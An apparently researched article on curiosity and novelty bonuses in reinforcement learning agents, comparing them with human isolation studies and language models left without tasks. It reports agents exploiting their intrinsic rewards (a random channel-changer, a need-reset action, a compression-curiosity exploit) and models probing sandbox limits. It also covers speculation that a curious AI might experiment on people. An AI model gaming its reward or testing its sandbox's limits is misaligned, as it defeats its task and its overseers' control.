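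No game in that study showed the problem with noise, so the researchers built a maze of nine rooms to produce it. They put a reward in the farthest room, then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Without the television, curious agents typically learned to reach the goal every time. With it, they were distracted and learned far more slowly, but the reward was enough for some to reach the goal consistently in the end.

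The same thing happened by accident in the distillation study. The Montezuma's Revenge emulator sometimes repeated the previous action at random. An agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms, because at the boundary it could never predict which room the next step would leave it in. It averaged 400 points, compared with 2,497 for an agent with no bonus.

Like the agent with the television, Austin Jones's volunteers preferred randomness when they pressed a button for coloured lights. An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep choosing randomness forever, but one rewarded for learning progress would stop once it had learned that the order was random. Over the length of Jones's sessions, the volunteers behaved more like the agent rewarded for prediction error.

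Burda and colleagues avoided the randomness by changing what the agent had to predict. Their agent learns to copy the output of a second neural network whose settings are random but fixed, so the right answer for a given picture never changes. Rewarded with both this bonus and the game's own points, the agent averaged a score of 8,152 and often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

This bonus also disappears once the copying network has adapted well enough, according to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023). *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the speed of the fading is not well defined, because it depends on how the network happens to learn. Nobody can therefore predict when such an agent will run out of novelty.

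Late in training, once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get reliably, it often began doing what looks like thrill-seeking, jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous positions are hard to reach, so they were still rare in the agent's experience and still earned it a novelty reward. If so, the agent turned to danger because it had run out of actions with larger rewards, not because it was growing more desperate. Dangerous positions had been giving it reward all along.

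### Learning progress and boredom

Learning progress is harder to measure than prediction error, which is one reason programmers long avoided it. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, train one model to predict the world and another to predict how wrong the first model was before its latest update. The reward is this predicted earlier error minus the first model's actual error after the update. Static on a screen produces the same large error before and after, so it earns no reward. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the reward is zero exactly when the first model has learned nothing. In noisy versions of a 3D maze and several Atari games, their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher than agents with other exploration bonuses.

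Once an agent of this kind has fully learned its world, only the task gives it a reason to prefer one action to another. It might also stop exploring too early. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a model's measured error can plateau while the model is still changing internally, and a bonus based on the change in error then shows no progress.

Yu, Chang and Kanai (2018), in *Boredom-driven curious learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients*, built boredom explicitly into the agent. One model predicts what will follow from each action, and a second tries to predict the same thing without being told the action. Boredom is the process of the second model catching up with the first, and the agent's reward is the amount of catching up that each experience allows. They compare this to a thrower who must keep inventing new throws for a catcher who is getting better. Agents with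 boredom built better models of their world than other curious agents did. The theory predicts that a curious agent without boredom becomes fixated on a few outcomes.

Yu and colleagues also considered what an agent should do when the second model has nothing left to learn. It could stop acting and save energy, or it could develop new behaviour. They built an agent that develops new behaviour. The Mars-500 crew, who shut themselves in their cabins after the simulated landing, behaved more like an agent that stops acting to save energy.

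### What the agent would pay for a door

Suppose an agent is in a room with four states and a door to ten states it has never seen. It receives a bonus of 1/√N on its Nth visit to a state. After about 100 visits to each state in the room, the agent earns a bonus of about 0.1 per step, or 1 over ten steps. Ten steps outside, each in a new state, earn 10. The agent therefore gains by leaving as long as going through the door reduces its task reward by less than 9.

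If the programmer rescales the bonus so that each step in the room always gives 1, every bonus is multiplied by 10 at 100 visits. Ten steps inside then give 10 and ten steps outside give 100, so the agent can gain up to 90 by going through the door. After N visits, the maximum gain is 10(1 − 1/√N) without rescaling and 10(√N − 1) with it.

| Visits to each state | Price with the plain bonus | Price with the rescaled bonus |
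|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 40 |
| 100 | 9 | 90 |
| 400 | 9.5 | 190 |
| 10,000 | 9.9 | 990 |

Without rescaling, the agent would never give up more than 10 units of reward to get out, however long it has been shut in, because a new state is never worth more than 1. With rescaling, the amount it would give up keeps growing with deprivation, and after a long enough wait it would accept any fixed penalty to get out. People have not done anything that extreme in any of the isolation cases.

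Programmers rescale the bonus because its size varies between games and over time, which makes it hard to find settings that work everywhere. Both 2018 studies divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus totals that the agent collects. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) describes an agent that subtracts the recent average bonus and divides by the recent standard deviation, with no upper limit. This comes closest to a novelty drive without a ceiling, because in a dull room the standard deviation shrinks and any surprise counts for more. *Spatial Graph Attention and Curiosity-driven Policy for Antiviral Drug Discovery* (2021) uses a similar formula but caps the result at a fixed maximum. Plain visit counts do not rescale the bonus, and neither does the learning-progress formula of Hou and colleagues.

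Rescaling has a milder effect in practice than in the example, because a running estimate includes the large early bonuses and so falls more slowly than the bonus does. If the divisor is the standard deviation of every bonus so far, the door is worth about 68 after 100 visits and about 410 after 10,000. Its value still grows without limit, but it would drop soon after the agent got out, as new bonuses raised the divisor.

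Most agents could not act on this value at first, because they learn what places are worth by visiting them. An agent that has never been through the door has no estimate of what lies behind it and would have to go through once by chance. Rescaling makes the agent learn far more from that first visit, but it does not make the agent look for the door.

### Giving an agent something like hunger

Unlike these bonuses, the reward that Metoyer (2026) tested in *Satisfied, Not Solving* was meant to copy a drive. His agent has three needs, which are to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each need lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and rises slightly at every step. The drive is the sum of the squared needs, and the agent earns reward when the drive falls. This is close to Hull's 1943 theory.

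Novelty is worth more to an agent with such a need the longer the agent goes without it, up to a limit. Each new view lowers the need for views by 0.1. Ignoring the need's slow rise, ten new views are worth 0.25 to an agent whose need is 0.5, and 1 to an agent whose need is at its maximum.

Agents driven by a growing need for new views explored poorly. In a small grid world where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, 17 of 20 agents with an ordinary novelty bonus learned the task. When agents had only the need for new views, 11 of 20 learned it if the need grew slowly and none did if it grew four times as fast. Agents whose need refilled learned no faster than agents whose need did not refill.

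Some agents with all three needs got stuck repeatedly picking up and dropping the key, which relieved one need while the need for new views stayed near its maximum. None of 20 did this when needs grew slowly, 9 of 20 did at a faster rate, and 18 of 20 did at a still faster rate. Finishing the task would have earned them much more reward. In a second task, agents stopped doing this during training.

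Rescaling mattered here too. Many programs standardise, within each batch of experience, how much better each action turned out than expected. At the middle rate of growth, 27 of 60 agents fell into the key habit with this step on, and none did with it off. Metoyer treats this comparison as exploratory.

He then gave the agents an action that reset all their needs to zero. Only 2 of 80 learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. Their choices stayed close to random rather than fixing on the reset, and at the slower rate of growth they pressed it less often than chance. But their needs stayed low, and nearly all of them missed the task, which would have yielded about twice as much. With a penalty of 0.1 per press, all 20 agents in one condition learned it. The agents resemble a person who relieves boredom with whatever is nearest and never gets round to anything better, but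 the cause is a flaw in how this program learns, and people may not share it.

### The dark room

A prediction-error bonus rewards an agent for finding what it can't predict, but some neuroscientists think that minds do the opposite. Karl Friston of University College London argues that living things act to minimise surprise, measured as −ln p, where p is the probability that the creature's own model gives to what it senses. It is unclear why such a mind would ever leave a dark, silent room, where nothing unpredictable happens, yet many of the Army's volunteers at Monterey asked to leave one.

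Friston, the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark answered the puzzle in 2012 by arguing that surprise depends on the agent's model. People expect light, food and company. Suppose a person's model gives a day of total darkness a probability of 0.01, and a cave fish's model gives it 0.99. The person's surprise is 4.6 and the fish's is 0.01, so the person leaves and the fish stays.

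In 2020 the psychologists Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that this lets the theory explain any behavior too easily. If someone leaves the room, they must have expected light, and if they stay, they must have expected darkness. Hebb's optimal level of arousal has the same weakness. People also expect many things they would rather avoid.

Anil Seth and colleagues replied that a creature minimises the surprise it expects in the future, which includes reducing its uncertainty, so in a dark room it would feel along the wall for a light switch. Friston, Clark and Sander Van de Cruys replied that creatures hold optimistic expectations and act to make them come true.

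Seth's reply in effect gives the surprise-minimiser a bonus for learning, which runs out once the creature knows the room and what lies outside it. Optimistic expectations would still move it after that, but then they alone would explain its behaviour, and the theory would need an independent way to identify them. Isolation studies could help, because the wish to leave should ease over the days if people's expectations adapt to the dark, and hold steady if evolution has fixed them. At Monterey, restlessness rose each day among men who stayed to the end, which neither version obviously predicts.

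Other researchers give the agent a motive that cannot run out. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) uses empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses. When the result of every action is certain, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. It is at most 2 bits in the room with four states, and about 3.8 bits with the door open and all 14 states in reach. These values are the same on the first day and the thousandth. In a simulated world of blocks, agents driven by empowerment rebuilt their surroundings to make more places reachable. Their motive is close to the one Robert White saw in people.

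*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent rewarded for keeping many different futures open, regardless of what it has already seen. The agent avoids dead ends, including death, and goes for food when its energy is low. A room where movements have random results can attract or repel the agent, depending on its settings, so a motive that never runs out can still draw an agent to noise.

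### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Artificial agents allow a cleaner test of an unmet novelty drive than prisoners or polar crews do, because a programmer can remove novelty without changing anything else. Six differences between agents and people limit how far the result applies to people.

1. With most bonuses, deprivation lowers what familiar things pay and leaves the value of new things unchanged. In people, the value of new things may rise as well.
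2. Bonuses usually operate during training. An agent that no longer learns keeps the habits the bonus taught it but receives nothing for new observations, so it has nothing to run short of.
3. The programmer decides what counts as new. Two screens that differ by one dot can be different states to a program and the same screen to a person.
4. A visit count never falls. People forget, and an old film can become interesting again.
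5. Simple agents have no daydreams to draw on, whereas people in dark rooms have plans, memories and mental images.
6. Fear, loneliness and discomfort explain much of why people leave isolation, and none of these agents has anything that plays the same part.

The experiments also do not show whether an agent feels anything when its novelty bonus fades. People find boredom unpleasant, but a smaller number in a learning rule is not necessarily unpleasant for the agent.

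### Would a curious AI be dangerous?

Schmidhuber, who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1991, is optimistic. He has said in interviews that curious AI systems will find life and human civilisation fascinating, at least until they understand them. He expects the systems to then become more interested in one another and in the resources of space, and to leave people alone for much the same reason that people mostly leave ants alone.

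Elon Musk made a simpler version of the argument when he launched xAI in July 2023. He wanted a "maximally curious" AI, and thought it would be good for humanity because a universe with people is more interesting than one without.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is seldom good for the flies. A curious AI might keep a few people, run experiments on them, or find something else more interesting. A novelty bonus does not make the agent care about its subjects' welfare.

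Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argued in a 2009 essay that human boredom is a valuable and peculiar trait that an AI will not acquire by default. He argued that an AI with a fixed goal would explore only until it found the best method and then repeat that method forever. He also objected to Schmidhuber's version of curiosity, which rewards an agent for getting better at compressing its data. Such an agent could build a box that produces encrypted data and then reveals the key, earning a large reward each time. The box is a noisy television designed to defeat a learning-progress bonus, because its output looks random until the key makes it learnable.

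The experiments give the critics more support than the optimists. Agents took the channel-changer when it was available, and some settled for resetting their needs or picking up the same key. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026), which favours building curious agents, says curiosity pushes an agent to expand what it can sense, do and delegate. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that an agent that gathers information indiscriminately may spend its lifetime on irrelevant facts. Such an agent would more often be useless than dangerous. The agents in the experiments are all far simpler than the AI that Musk and Yudkowsky have in mind.

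In the door example, an agent whose novelty bonus is capped will not accept a large loss to see something new, while one whose bonus is rescaled eventually might. But the cap only limits losses that the agent's reward includes. If opening the door harms someone and the reward ignores that harm, the capped agent will open it as readily as the other. Musk's argument holds only if people stay more interesting alive and free than in any other arrangement, and a programmer who could guarantee that would probably find it easier to put people's welfare into the reward directly.

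### Language models with nothing to do

Researchers have begun to leave language models alone to see what they do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten models, most of them small or at least a generation old, a folder of records, such as a hospital's staffing tables, and up to 50 turns. In some runs the prompt gave no task, only words such as "Do what you want." In 80.3 per cent of those runs the model wrote nothing and continued to the turn limit. Models often re-read files, which a visit-count bonus would reward least.

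Models in a nearly empty sandbox showed what looks like restlessness. They tested the limits of their environment in 0.87 turns per run, compared with 0.34 when they had records to read. The mice in an empty chamber behaved similarly, but the models' probing was mostly reasoning about blocked software imports, with few attempts to escape. The models also re-read less in the sandbox, in 13.9 turns compared with 17.7 when they had records.

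More capable models do more when left without a task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each for ten cycles, with memory but no task. In seven runs, the models took on projects, such as designing an algorithm based on ant trails. In four they experimented on their own thinking, and in seven they reflected philosophically on their nature. OpenAI's two models always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy. Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect training data and design. The prompt also described each model as built for "continuous exploration", and the system could warn a model whose reflections became too similar, though it rarely did so in ten cycles.

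Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left 13 copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each. The agents climbed hills, stacked cubes, bowled with a rock and measured how high they could throw a block. One spent the second half of its stay arranging the same twelve cubes into a different pattern every hour, including several constellations. It was making its own variety from unchanging materials, as people isolated in caves and cells have done. Between activities, some agents rested, answering each automatic prompt to continue with a single dot. But a file in each agent's workspace described it as curious and easily bored, so an agent that acted bored was following its instructions. The researchers also ran five agents without the file, but none of the agents in either group had a novelty bonus.

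Conversations between two copies of a model tend to narrow. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) describes Anthropic's finding that copies of Claude 4, told only to interact, drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models from different companies reached this state in the first half of their dialogues and stayed there. These conversations settled on a theme, whereas a novelty drive should push a conversation away from a theme as it grows stale.

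None of this tests a novelty drive, because nobody gave these models one. They learned to predict text and then to follow instructions and finish tasks. Models often repeat themselves even when they have a task, and *DeLoop* (2026) notes that one agent system flags a model as stuck when the same action returns the same result four times in a row. Varied text is also poor evidence of a novelty drive, since a model can produce it by choosing among likely words at random. According to *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), research on curiosity has shifted its focus from what surprises an agent to what the agent is coming to understand, and choosing words at random involves no understanding.

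To test this properly, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, giving only one a bonus for learning progress. They would then keep both in an unchanging environment for different lengths of time while training continued, and offer unfamiliar documents that the models could see only by giving up increasing amounts of task reward. If only the copy trained with the bonus gave up more reward after longer waits, the bonus would have produced something like a drive.

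Without such a comparison, ordinary causes of unprompted activity can't be ruled out. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) starts inspecting files and building tools overnight without a request from the user, because its software sends it a message when the user has been away for more than 30 minutes.
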